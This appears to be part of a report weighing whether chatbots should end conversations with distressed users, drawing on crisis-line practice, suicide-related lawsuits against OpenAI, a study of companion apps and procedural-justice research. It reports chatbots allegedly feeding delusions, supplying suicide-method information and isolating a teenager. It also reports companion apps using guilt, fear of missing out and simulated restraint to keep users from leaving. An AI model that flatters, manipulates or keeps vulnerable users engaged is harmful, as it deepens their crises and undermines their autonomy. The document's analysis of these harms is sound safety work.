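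It suggests that services consider a model developed by University of Melbourne researchers. Each frequent caller gets a dedicated, specially trained worker and set times to ring, and the service builds better links with family doctors and other care. Within a call, the worker can focus on one problem but still has to check the person's safety. 988 Lifeline's *Guidance for Supporting Familiar Individuals* advises counsellors to suggest that callers raise a recurring problem with their therapist. With the caller's consent, counsellors can also tell the therapist about the calls.

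Some crisis centres are less generous in practice. ABC News' *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers* reports that short-staffed 988 centres use names, numbers or even "the sound of their voice" to identify repeat callers, whose service they may then limit. Vibrant told ABC News that centres can decide for themselves how to deal with familiar callers. Experts objected that restricting these callers goes against best practice when ordinary therapy is so hard to get.

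None of this proves that staying on the line saves lives. The Australian figure measures workload. 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* describes a 2015 review in which 122 of 134 centres (91%) offered some kind of follow-up, but that doesn't show what happened to the people they contacted. 988 Lifeline also reports that follow-up reduces the use of emergency services, which is a real benefit but doesn't show what hanging up does. Because hanging up on suicidal callers at random for an experiment would be indefensible, better evidence will probably have to come from comparing options that a service could ethically offer, such as set call times and unlimited calls.

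Crisis lines limit calls mainly because other people are waiting and because abuse wears out their staff. A chatbot can talk to many people at once, and the second reason applies only if Claude can suffer, which Anthropic doesn't claim to know. A chatbot therefore has less reason than a counsellor to end a conversation. It also has less to offer by staying, because it can't hand the person over to a supervisor or arrange a visit from a mobile crisis team.

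Crisis lines also end ordinary calls. They don't provide continuous counselling, and LifeLine International warns that unmanaged frequent calling can harm the caller. Their practice is good support for checking for danger before closing a conversation and letting the person come back afterwards, but much weaker support for never closing one.

### When staying goes badly

The model can stay in the conversation and still refuse, even if the woman asks for a lethal dose twenty times. But each request is another chance for it to give a harmful answer. If it did so for 1% of such requests, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 requests would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real errors aren't independent, and the chance may be higher if a user rewords the question after each refusal.

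A model can also withhold the dose and still answer badly. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid reflecting people's feelings back in a way that amplifies them, an easy mistake for a listener trying to be sympathetic. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations, its replies on harm-reduction topics were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. Instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without that prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so those results don't directly show how the finished product behaves.

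Long conversations make all this harder. A model works from the text of the conversation so far, and the company's original instructions become a shrinking part of it. Anthropic attaches a reminder to some users' messages to help Claude keep to its instructions over a long conversation, presumably because Claude sometimes drifts from them. Danger can also build up gradually through messages that each look harmless. OpenAI announced safety updates in May 2026 to help ChatGPT recognise this.

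People who favour staying can reply that these are reasons to improve the conversation, which a company can do without closing it. It can repeat the instructions, as Anthropic does, or switch to a safer model, as OpenAI does. Claude can also give shorter replies, as Anthropic advises in both of its prompts for when a conversation "feels risky or off".

They can also point out that ending a chat the way Anthropic does wouldn't do much to stop a determined user. She could immediately open a new chat, or edit her last message and try different wording. In a new chat, the long conversation would at least no longer influence the model, but the woman might have to explain everything again, and she might not bother.

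The reply is weakest when the model is contributing to the harm, as it may be with people who depend on it or whose delusions it has encouraged. Continuing with the same model could then be worse for them than ending the chat. Someone committed to staying would want the company to change the model or bring in a person before ending the chat. That requires detecting that the conversation has gone wrong, and a model that has spent hours agreeing with the user is poorly suited to do so.

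## The case for ending the conversation

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether the numbers on his electricity bills could contain a message. The chatbot calls the idea interesting and helps him look for patterns. It is more likely to agree again after agreeing once, and the man keeps returning with more bills and more confidence. After three weeks he is sleeping four hours a night and has told nobody else. If the chatbot now suggests seeing a doctor, the suggestion comes at the end of a very long conversation in which it has agreed with him from the start.

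People who want chatbots to be able to end conversations are thinking of cases where the conversation itself does harm. This may be true when someone relies on a chatbot in place of friends, or keeps returning to it to plan a suicide. If the conversation is harmful, continuing it would add to the harm, even if the replies are kind.

### The proposal that chatbots "hang up"

In *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025), James O'Donnell argued that companies should cut off people who show signs of harmful use, as one safety measure among several. He argued that chatbots' ability to produce endless humanlike, authoritative text can feed delusions and deepen mental health crises. He cited psychiatrists at King's College London who had analysed more than a dozen cases of delusional thinking involving chatbots. Some of the people had no psychiatric history,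 and some stopped taking their medication. Companies prefer to redirect such conversations by declining a topic or suggesting help, but O'Donnell thought users could get around this too easily.

The experts he interviewed were more cautious. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist at Dartmouth, told him that chatbots tend to be too agreeable, which can conflict with good mental health practice. That supports O'Donnell's account of the problem more than his proposed solution. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that simply stopping can be dangerous once a user has formed an extreme bond. She suggested that a conversation might be ended when the model is encouraging someone to shun real relationships or when the conversation has delusional themes.

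OpenAI told O'Donnell that experts had advised it that continuing to talk might be better than cutting people off. It also pointed to its reminders to take breaks. Anthropic had no plans to use its chat-ending feature to protect people. O'Donnell accepted that the rules would be hard to write, but he thought letting conversations run forever was also a choice.

Pistilli's triggers are better than a rule based on how upset the user is. A grieving widow may be very distressed in a conversation that helps her, while the man with the bills may be cheerful.

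### What the Raine family asked a court to order

One of O'Donnell's examples was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, and their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a fuller *First Amended Complaint* in October. The parents allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months it became his closest confidant. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods of suicide and kept talking after he showed it evidence of an earlier attempt.

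According to Fortune's report on the suit (2025), OpenAI's systems had identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI could already detect the danger but lacked an effective rule for acting on it.

The family's most specific charge is that OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with a rule against quitting conversations about mental health. They allege that the company made this change in May 2024, five days before it launched the model Adam used. They say it also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025.

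According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the complaint from the family's side, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and 17% of them contained it, or roughly 50 a day. The timing fits the family's argument that the February change made things worse, but Adam might have written more about self-harm under any rule if his condition was deteriorating.

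From the start, the family wanted the court to make OpenAI end such conversations automatically, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported in August. The amended complaint words this demand in two ways. The final list of remedies asks for termination "when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed", while an earlier passage asks for it "for self-harm content", which is considerably broader. The broader version would cut off someone who writes that he hurt himself last night and is frightened, and the narrower one might too.

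The parents also want age checks, parental controls, refusals that users can't get around, and mandatory reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. For a teenager living at home, the chat would close at about the time a parent found out. This is much better than only closing the chat. But the demand to end conversations applies to adults too, and an adult who lives alone could lose the conversation without anyone else learning of the danger.

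OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

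OpenAI presents the hundred referrals as evidence that ChatGPT tried to get Adam help. Someone who favours ending the conversation could reply that another helpline number does little if the chat then continues as before. Neither argument shows what Adam would have done if the chat had closed.

### Where the lawsuits stand

*Order Re* (2026), a California court order on coordinating the suits against OpenAI, lists the Raine case. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. There seems to have been no trial yet, and no ruling on whether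 ChatGPT contributed to any of the deaths.

One of the newest suits concerns Charbel Habib's son Mathias, who was 15 and lived in Lebanon when he died by suicide in April 2026. The suit alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If so, this happened months after OpenAI introduced parental controls.

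*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes related cases in other courts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

A federal suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions. Courthouse News reported that in April 2026 the judge declined to pause the suit in favour of a similar state case. That decision was procedural, so it doesn't support the allegation.

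At least one judge has kept a chatbot user's account blocked, but to protect someone other than the user. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and the judge kept it blocked. The argument for blocking him depends on her safety, so the case is weak evidence about whether ending a conversation helps a user who is a danger only to himself.

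### Companion apps that hold on to people

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives good reason to doubt a claim a company might make, that never ending a conversation leaves the decision to the user. The paper examines what happens when users say goodbye on apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner.

The researchers first tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. The AI model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers sorted the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none of them.

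They then recruited volunteers to test five of the tactics. The 1,161 people in the analysis each talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the share of the apps' manipulative replies that used each tactic, and the average number of messages participants sent after the chatbot's farewell.

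| Chatbot's response to a goodbye | What it does | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer before going | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
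| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts out stopping the user from leaving | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Plain farewell | Wishes the user well | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell, which held them for an average of 16 seconds. Hinting at something left to say worked best, with an average of 98 seconds. Curiosity seemed to drive the response to the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent to the other chatbots. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person was being polite. Some people reassured the chatbot before they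 left.

In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In another, people read the farewells and rated the company behind them. The needy and coercive messages made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it, but the hint had no measurable negative effect. A company that relied on complaints to find problems would therefore miss the hint, even though it was the most effective way of keeping people in the chat.

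The researchers left out general assistants such as ChatGPT and didn't select people in distress. The audit also can't show that the companies intended the tactics, since a model could have picked up clingy goodbyes from human writing. But the experiments show that what a chatbot writes when a user says goodbye changes how long people stay, even when they don't enjoy it, so continuing the conversation is not a neutral choice.

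The study directly implies that a chatbot should let users leave when they want to. Ending the conversation with someone who wants to continue is a much larger step, and the study offers little support for it.

### Softer ways to stop

Most of what companies have tried is milder than ending the conversation outright.

A break prompt interrupts the user but lets them carry on. ChatGPT shows one in long sessions, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The prompt is easy to adopt because users can ignore it without consequence, but that also makes it weak. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people stop when they see the prompt, or whether those who stop feel any better.

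A session limit closes the chat after a fixed time, whatever the user is writing about. Character.AI, one of the companion apps in the Harvard study, announced in October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Until then, it limited their daily chat time, initially to two hours. There seems to be no published data on where those teenagers went afterwards or how they were doing.

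A time limit's one procedural advantage is neutrality. It applies to everyone, so the user has no reason to take it as a judgment on what she said. But it also applies regardless of what she said, so it could cut off the woman with the tablets two minutes after she first mentioned them.

The Harvard experiments give a hint of how a time limit might work, because the researchers told participants to say goodbye after a set time. When the reply was a plain farewell, most left almost immediately. But these were strangers paid for a 15-minute task, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year would probably be harder to send away.

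In a pause with a return time, the chatbot closes the conversation and tells the user when it will reopen. Some chatbot users already experience such pauses when they reach their plan's usage limit, although the reason there is cost. Some crisis services similarly give frequent callers set call times. A pause until the next afternoon might let the man with the bills get a night's sleep and have some contact with other people, without suggesting that the chatbot has rejected him. Nobody seems to have published a test of such pauses with distressed users.

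The mildest option is for the chatbot to change the topic but keep listening to the user. OpenAI's rule against changing or quitting the conversation appears to forbid this as well. Changing the topic is also the easiest of these measures to undo, because the user can change it back. If the chatbot doesn't say that it is changing the topic, the user may feel ignored.

### False alarms

Ending chats automatically would mostly cut off the wrong people unless detection were extremely accurate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would end the chats of 1,350 people who showed those signs and 9,985 who didn't, so 88% of the endings would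 be mistakes.

Many of the 9,985 people flagged by mistake would lose little. A nurse or a crime novelist, for example, would be annoyed and start again. The more serious problem is that ending the conversation also cuts off the 1,350 people the detector flagged correctly, and better detection would not reduce that problem.

A rule based on a pattern over weeks would make fewer mistakes than one based on a single message. It could also include a check of the model's messages, as Pistilli's first trigger requires. If the model has been agreeing with a delusion or belittling the user's family, the company has a reason to end the conversation that doesn't depend on guessing the user's state of mind.

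The argument for a hard stop is therefore much stronger for the man with the bills than for the woman with the tablets. Another hour of chat will probably add to the problem for him, and he can wait until tomorrow, which she may not be able to do.

### New chats and other apps

A determined user can often open a new chat, as with Anthropic's feature. A company could pause the whole account instead, but people can also make new accounts. In lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, plaintiffs allege that the shooter opened a second ChatGPT account and continued the same conversations, according to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs in such cases. The allegation concerns violence, but a suicidal user could do the same.

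A user can also leave ChatGPT for another company's app, such as PolyBuzz, which used manipulative tactics in 59% of its replies to goodbyes in the Harvard audit. Or he could download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can end the conversation or notice that it has gone wrong. One company's strict rule could make its own product safer but leave some of its users worse off.

The objection that users can switch to another chatbot is weaker for people who act on impulse, because opening another app takes some effort. A person who has to explain three weeks of electricity bills to a new chatbot might also notice how the explanation sounds. But the same effort could deter someone who was about to ask for help.

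### Losing a companion suddenly

Pistilli's warning about extreme bonds has some support. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions similar to grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. O'Donnell mentions that users also grieved in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an older model. The company brought it back for paying customers within days.

Both were lasting changes, so they probably exaggerate the effect of closing one chat when the user can start another. But they may understate the effect in one respect, because Replika's users all lost the feature together and could blame the company. A person whose own chat closes may conclude that he did something wrong, especially if he is already ashamed, like the gambler. Warning him first, giving the true reason and telling him when he can come back might make the closure less hurtful.

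No published study seems to have measured what distressed users do after a chatbot ends a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested people who were already saying goodbye, and the reports of grief are about changes to a whole service. Nobody therefore knows how many distressed users would ring a friend, go to bed, open another app or hurt themselves. Companies could start finding out without experimenting on anyone in crisis. They could randomly assign heavy users who show no sign of suicide risk to pauses of different lengths, then ask them a week later how they had slept, whom they had talked to and whether they had used another chatbot instead.

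## The objection that fair treatment can disguise a bad decision

A warning, a true reason and a time to come back might all make the end of a conversation less hurtful. Sceptics worry that if the company was wrong to end it, a user who feels less hurt is also less likely to object, and the company can leave its mistake uncorrected.

A kind refusal can also disguise a bad decision. If the chatbot kindly declined to discuss eviction because the woman with the tablets was distressed, she might thank it and go to bed, not knowing that the deadline to answer her landlord's notice was the next day. A curt refusal might have annoyed her enough to ring a tenants' advice service.

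### Goffman's con men

*On Cooling the Mark Out*, by the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), is the classic account of this kind of soothing. A "mark" is the victim of a confidence trick. Once the con men have his money he may go to the police, so one of them, whom Goffman calls the cooler, sometimes stays behind to calm him down. The mark has lost both his money and his belief that he was too shrewd to be fooled. The cooler helps him find a way of seeing himself that he can live with, so that he will "accept the inevitable and quietly go home".

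Goffman thought respectable organisations did the same thing. Large shops have complaint departments, and restaurants have hostesses who pacify offended customers. These businesses have a stronger obligation than swindlers to calm people down, because they can't leave town afterwards.

Some of the cooler's techniques would look natural in a chatbot. He lets the mark vent, since complaints tend to weaken once fully expressed. He may stall, so that the mark gets used to the loss before being certain of it, or offer a lesser substitute, as when a rejected lover is asked to stay friends. Goffman adds that the cooler has to befriend the mark beforehand to have an acceptable reason for staying around, which a chatbot already has if it has talked to someone every night for months.

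If the cooling fails, the mark may complain to a higher authority, or stay on but "turn sour". Some marks break down, and Goffman mentions suicide attempts. A company therefore has both humane and selfish reasons to soothe a distressed user, and the user can't easily tell which are behind the soothing.

The essay gives examples but no data, and its comparison with crime makes all consolation look suspicious. But Goffman's examples include doctors who help a family face a death, which few people would call a swindle. Consolation does harm mainly when the person still has something to gain by objecting. The woman could keep her home by contesting the refusal to discuss eviction, but she has nothing to gain by contesting the refusal of a lethal dose.

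Goffman believed that guilt made "cooling", or consoling people so that they accept a loss, unpleasant for those who did it. They found it hard to ignore suffering when someone brought it to them, which made the job "a species of dirty work". A company that gives the job to software spares its staff this guilt and so removes one of the few natural limits on cooling.

### The judge who put on his robe

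In *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), the law and policy scholar Robert MacCoun reviewed three decades of procedural justice research and called fair process a double-edged sword. He accepted that people care deeply about voice and dignity, but worried that authorities could exploit this as an easy way to distract people from unfair results.

He describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients. One lawyer feared that his client would refuse because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe, took her to an empty courtroom and let her speak from the witness stand. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement. Another time, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

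The studies in the review suggest that the executive had a point. One study pooled data on people whose lawsuits had gone to non-binding arbitration in federal courts. They could accept the award or insist on a trial, and their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20). Another study covered 996 people who had lost their jobs. Their treatment during the dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they filed a claim, ahead of the money they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by treating people in a way that seemed honest and respectful. Much of that saving might be lawyers' fees and hopeless claims, but some of it could be compensation that workers deserved but never claimed.

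Even the early laboratory trials show that a procedure can feel fair without getting things right. People rated the adversary trial as the fairest, yet MacCoun reports that it gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the facts than the inquisitorial trial did.

Several critics have drawn political conclusions from this research. Craig Haney, in an essay called "Let Them Eat Due Process", argued that the American preoccupation with procedure diverts attention from large social inequalities. Dennis Fox complained of a "legitimacy trap", in which psychologists assume that authorities should have more legitimacy because legitimacy increases compliance. Tyler held that the study of procedural justice is neutral about the quality of the legal system. That is reasonable for a researcher, but a company that uses the findings to write its refusals can't claim the same neutrality.

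Fair treatment doesn't always persuade people to accept a bad decision. In one experiment that MacCoun cites, participants had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, and they judged his conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Other experiments found that having a say mattered less to people who already knew what others had received. Both results suggest that people rely on the process most when they can't judge the outcome directly. This makes chatbot users vulnerable, because they rarely know what the chatbot told anyone else. A frightened tenant may have no idea whether a chatbot could safely answer her question.

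### Having a say after the decision

The best evidence that voice works without power comes from a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, which MacCoun describes. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three conditions in a simulated job where the experimenter set their workload.

| Condition | What the experimenter did | Could speaking change the workload? |
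|---|---|---|
| No voice | Set the workload without asking for opinions | – |
| Voice before the decision | Announced a demanding tentative workload, asked for views, then moved towards what the students wanted | Yes |
| Voice after the decision | Announced a final workload, said it would not change, asked for views anyway, then calmly repeated it | No |

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, even though the experimenter had told them that their views would change nothing. They also felt, wrongly, that they had more control. Lind and his colleagues pointed out that the effect should be stronger when an authority hides that nobody will act on what people say.

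The comparison between speaking after the decision and not speaking at all is fairly easy to interpret. The advantage of speaking beforehand is harder to interpret because those students also saw the experimenter give way. The experiment can't show how much of their extra satisfaction came from being able to influence the decision and how much from getting a lighter workload.

People may not even have to give their views to see a procedure as fair. The thesis *Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to give their views predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they gave them did not. A company could therefore seem somewhat fairer by offering an appeal box that hardly anyone uses.

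Real influence still matters. In *Voice Content*, Menke (1990) asked 104 students to react to a simulated performance appraisal, varying how respectful the manager was and how much the students' comments seemed to matter. Both respect and apparent influence raised the students' fairness ratings. What the students wrote did not differ noticeably between the conditions, so a company probably couldn't tell from users' messages whether they believed anyone would act on what they said.

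These participants were all students with little at stake. Depressed people might be harder to fool, since MacCoun cites research in which they were better than others at judging whether their actions affected what happened. But nobody should rely on this to protect a user in crisis, and realising that nothing she says matters could make her feel worse.

### When a hearing makes people angrier

Robert Folger, who coined the term "voice" for having a say in a decision, also identified its main risk, the frustration effect. People have their say, the bad result continues anyway, and they end up more resentful than if nobody had asked them. The usual benefit of voice is much better established, so it matters which conditions produce frustration instead.

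One disappointing result is compatible with an honest hearing, but after several in a row people start to suspect that the hearings are a sham. A polite hearing is also less likely to persuade someone who lost that the result was fair if he then hears a peer call it unfair. Folger's later theory adds that discontent is greatest when the authority justifies the result poorly and people can easily imagine a better result.

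Inviting people to take part in a decision can also create expectations. *Procedural Justice and the Risks of Consumer Voting* (2019) reports eight studies of companies that let customers vote on decisions. Inviting a vote implies certain promises, and customers react badly when the company breaks them. The decision-maker's manner may also matter. In two laboratory experiments in *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?*, people who spoke after a decision felt worse and were more inclined to withdraw than people who spoke before it, but only when the leader seemed confident.

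A long conversation with a chatbot can meet nearly all of these conditions. The gambler who wants a forged bank letter might explain himself ten times and get ten sympathetic refusals, all in the same confident tone. He can easily picture a better result, because the chatbot writes other letters for him. He could find plenty of people on a forum who have had the same experience. By the tenth refusal, another "tell me more about that" could make him angrier than a plain no.

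This partly answers the sceptics, because hearing people out without considering what they say may stop working once they notice. But new users, like the woman who asked about eviction only once, get less protection than regular users because they have had fewer chances to notice.

### Asking a question that can't change the answer

When a chatbot asks the woman why she wants to know about her tablets, she has a real say only if her answer could get her the number. But then she could also get it by lying. If no answer could get her the number, the chatbot is asking her to argue a case it has already decided.

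The security worry is serious. Suppose that 1,000 nurses and 1,000 people at risk ask a chatbot how much of a drug would be fatal, and it asks each of them why. If 950 of the nurses say they are nurses and 200 of the people at risk say the same, about 17% of those claims are false. That is already far too many if the chatbot tells everyone who makes the claim what the lethal dose is. If people learn that the claim works and 800 of those at risk make it, the false share rises to about 46%, and the question becomes almost useless. Asking it also rewards lying, since a suicidal person who answers honestly gets nothing. OpenAI's rule against deciding on illicit requests by asking about intent makes sense for this reason.

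This argument against listening is weaker when the request is less dangerous. Someone who lies to get an explanation of eviction law gains little that could hurt anyone. The chatbot should let people persuade it in such cases, because a mistaken refusal may do more damage than an answer it should have withheld.

The chatbot can keep its rule about the tablets fixed and tell her so before it asks what happened tonight. Her answer can still shape the rest of the conversation, but the chatbot has to use it, or it is again only pretending that her input matters.

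The 1990 experiment suggests that listening to people can still benefit them when they are told openly that the decision is fixed. But students who were clearly told the decision was final still overestimated their control over it. A distressed user may also keep hoping that the right words will change the decision, so the chatbot might have to repeat patiently that they won't.

### Judging fairness from outside

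Defenders of fair process can reply that the sceptics have described a process that only looks fair. Someone other than the user can check much of what makes a process fair. Two of Leventhal's criteria are especially useful for this, because an auditor can find out whether decisions rest on good information and whether the authority reverses its mistakes, regardless of what users think.

The reply is sound, but it leaves less evidence to rely on. Bobocel and Gosse note that the vast majority of experiments on procedural justice have varied voice, and that accuracy and consistency have received much less attention. The research is therefore strongest on voice, which worries sceptics most and is probably the easiest of the three to fake.

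An appeal lets what a user says affect the decision, provided that someone who can change the decision reads it. For the woman, this could be as simple as a button for reporting that the chatbot has misunderstood her, which would prompt a second check that night. But a right to contest is not enough. All the litigants in the arbitration study could have asked for a trial, and those who felt fairly treated were less likely to do so. A company should therefore also look for mistakes that nobody reports.

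Hearings can also create more work for the authority. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced arbitration for small car-accident claims to save court time. MacCoun reports that cases took longer and that private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because people who would have settled chose a hearing instead. A chatbot company takes on little extra work when it lets users talk, but it would take on more if humans had to read the appeals.

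A true reason helps people object to a decision as well as accept it. If the chatbot tells the woman it is avoiding legal questions because she seems too upset to deal with them, she can answer that not knowing is what upsets her. She can't argue with "I want to make sure you're supported", because it gives her nothing to correct. MacCoun mentions evidence that disadvantaged people readily accept empty explanations of their position, so a reason that satisfies the user may still be a poor one.

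It is hard to tell from results alone whether fair treatment has disguised a bad decision. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) measured theft in factories during a temporary 15% pay cut. Theft rose, but less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and sensitively, and workers there felt less unfairly paid. The explanation would have helped workers understand a real problem if the company had no alternative, but quietened people with a good complaint if it did. The effect on theft could have been the same in both cases.

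*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), an article about criminal law, argues that a system should usually try to be seen as both just in its results and legitimate. In the uncommon cases where it can pursue only one, the article favors a reputation for just results. A chatbot company with a limited budget could reasonably go further and correct its wrong refusals before it improves the wording of the others.

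Some acceptance is also good for people. Psychologists distinguish changing one's circumstances from adjusting to them, and MacCoun points out that healthy development requires both. If a refusal is right and final, it is kind to help the woman stop fighting it and get through the night.

### Tests that separate fair treatment from pacification

A company can run the same conversation with a chatbot a hundred times with one fact changed, which judges can't do with a court case. That makes several of the sceptics' questions testable.

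Testers can check whether a stated reason is true by removing the detail it cites and running the conversation again. If the chatbot says it won't discuss eviction because the woman mentioned her tablets, they can delete that mention and leave everything else unchanged. If it still refuses, the reason was false or at least incomplete. They need to run each version many times, because a model's replies vary by chance. They should also test the whole product, since a separate filter may have made the decision and the model may have generated a reason without any information about why.

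Testers can check whether a chatbot's clarifying question serves a purpose by answering it in very different ways. It does if the answers change the help the chatbot gives, even if the chatbot always withholds the lethal dose. If an angry tenant, a frightened tenant and a nurse all get the same reply, the company should remove the question or make use of the answers.

A good way to check a company's appeals process is to plant some refusals that experts agree are wrong, appeal against them through the ordinary channel, and measure how many the company reverses and how quickly. Speed matters because a correct reply next week would not help a tenant who has one day left to act. Counting the appeals a company receives is less useful because it provides little evidence of whether anyone reads them.

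It also helps to ask whether the user would still think the treatment fair if they knew how it worked. The students in the 1990 experiment knew the decision was final and still valued the chance to speak. The woman in the empty courtroom might have felt differently if she had known the lawyers had already agreed terms and the judge had put on his robe to get her to accept them.

The most direct test would compare how often people contest correct and mistaken refusals. A company could run this test on low-risk requests from users who show no sign of distress, randomly varying the style of the refusal. The figures below are invented and based on 1,000 refusals, 100 of them mistaken.

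| Style of refusal | Total complaints | Complaints about the 100 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 200 | 20 |
| Soothing, with no real reason | 50 | 5 |
| Respectful, with a specific true reason | 75 | 30 |

The soothing style gets the fewest complaints, so a company that only counted complaints would choose it and hear about just five of its mistakes. Giving a specific reason produces more complaints, including six times as many about real errors, because users can see when the reason doesn't fit them. Real users might not behave this way, but a company could find out within weeks.

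## What police trials show about fair treatment and bad news

Researchers have run several trials with police forces that compare ways of treating people. These are harder to run than a chatbot company's comparison of two styles of refusal, because police forces have to persuade officers to change how they talk. Most of the trials kept the substance of an encounter the same, such as a breath test or a closed investigation, and varied how officers handled it. They can therefore test whether officers' manner affected how people responded, which the correlations in the 123 policing studies could not.

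A police trial in Australia found small benefits from fair treatment, but a Scottish trial modelled on it seems to have done slight harm. The trials most like a chatbot refusal, in which officers phoned crime victims whose cases the police had closed, gave conflicting results.

### Breath tests in Queensland

Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012) ran what they describe as the first randomised field trial of procedural justice in everyday policing, reported in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*. Between December 2009 and June 2010, they randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, 30 to the usual procedure and 30 to a new one. At each roadblock, six to ten officers waved drivers over and tested them for alcohol. The usual test took less than 20 seconds.

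Officers using the new procedure carried a card covering the four parts of procedural justice. They told drivers that the stop was random, which showed neutrality, and said they worried that drunk drivers would hurt themselves or others, which showed their motives. They asked for ideas about preventing crime to give drivers a voice. They finished by thanking drivers and mentioning something they had done right. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, officers could use their own words but had to cover all four parts, and a supervisor checked that they did.

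Drivers who heard the longer script thought the police had treated them more fairly, so the officers seem to have delivered it as planned. The effects on other attitudes were small. Satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than about 57% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. Drivers who heard the script were also slightly more likely to say they had done what the officer told them, but the difference was only 0.07 standard deviations, which would put the average driver above about 53% of those who didn't hear it.

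Drivers who heard the script were also more likely to say that the stop had changed how they thought about the police (17.4% against 12.5%) and about drinking and driving (18% against 15%). The questionnaire didn't measure the direction of these changes, so some drivers may have come away thinking less of the police.

The researchers handed out 21,000 paper questionnaires and got back 2,762, or 13.2%. Drivers who heard the script replied slightly less often than those who didn't (about 12% against 14%). If the longer stop irritated some of them enough to throw the questionnaire away, the results look better than they should. CrimeSolutions reports that the researchers compared the groups with standard tests that treat each driver as independent. Drivers at one roadblock all met the same few officers, so these tests can make small differences look more certain than they are.

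The trial's main limitation for this report is that hardly anyone in it got bad news. Drivers under the alcohol limit could leave, and presumably most drivers were under it. The trial shows that a considerate manner can slightly improve people's experience of a minor inconvenience, but it offers very little evidence about people who want something badly and can't have it.

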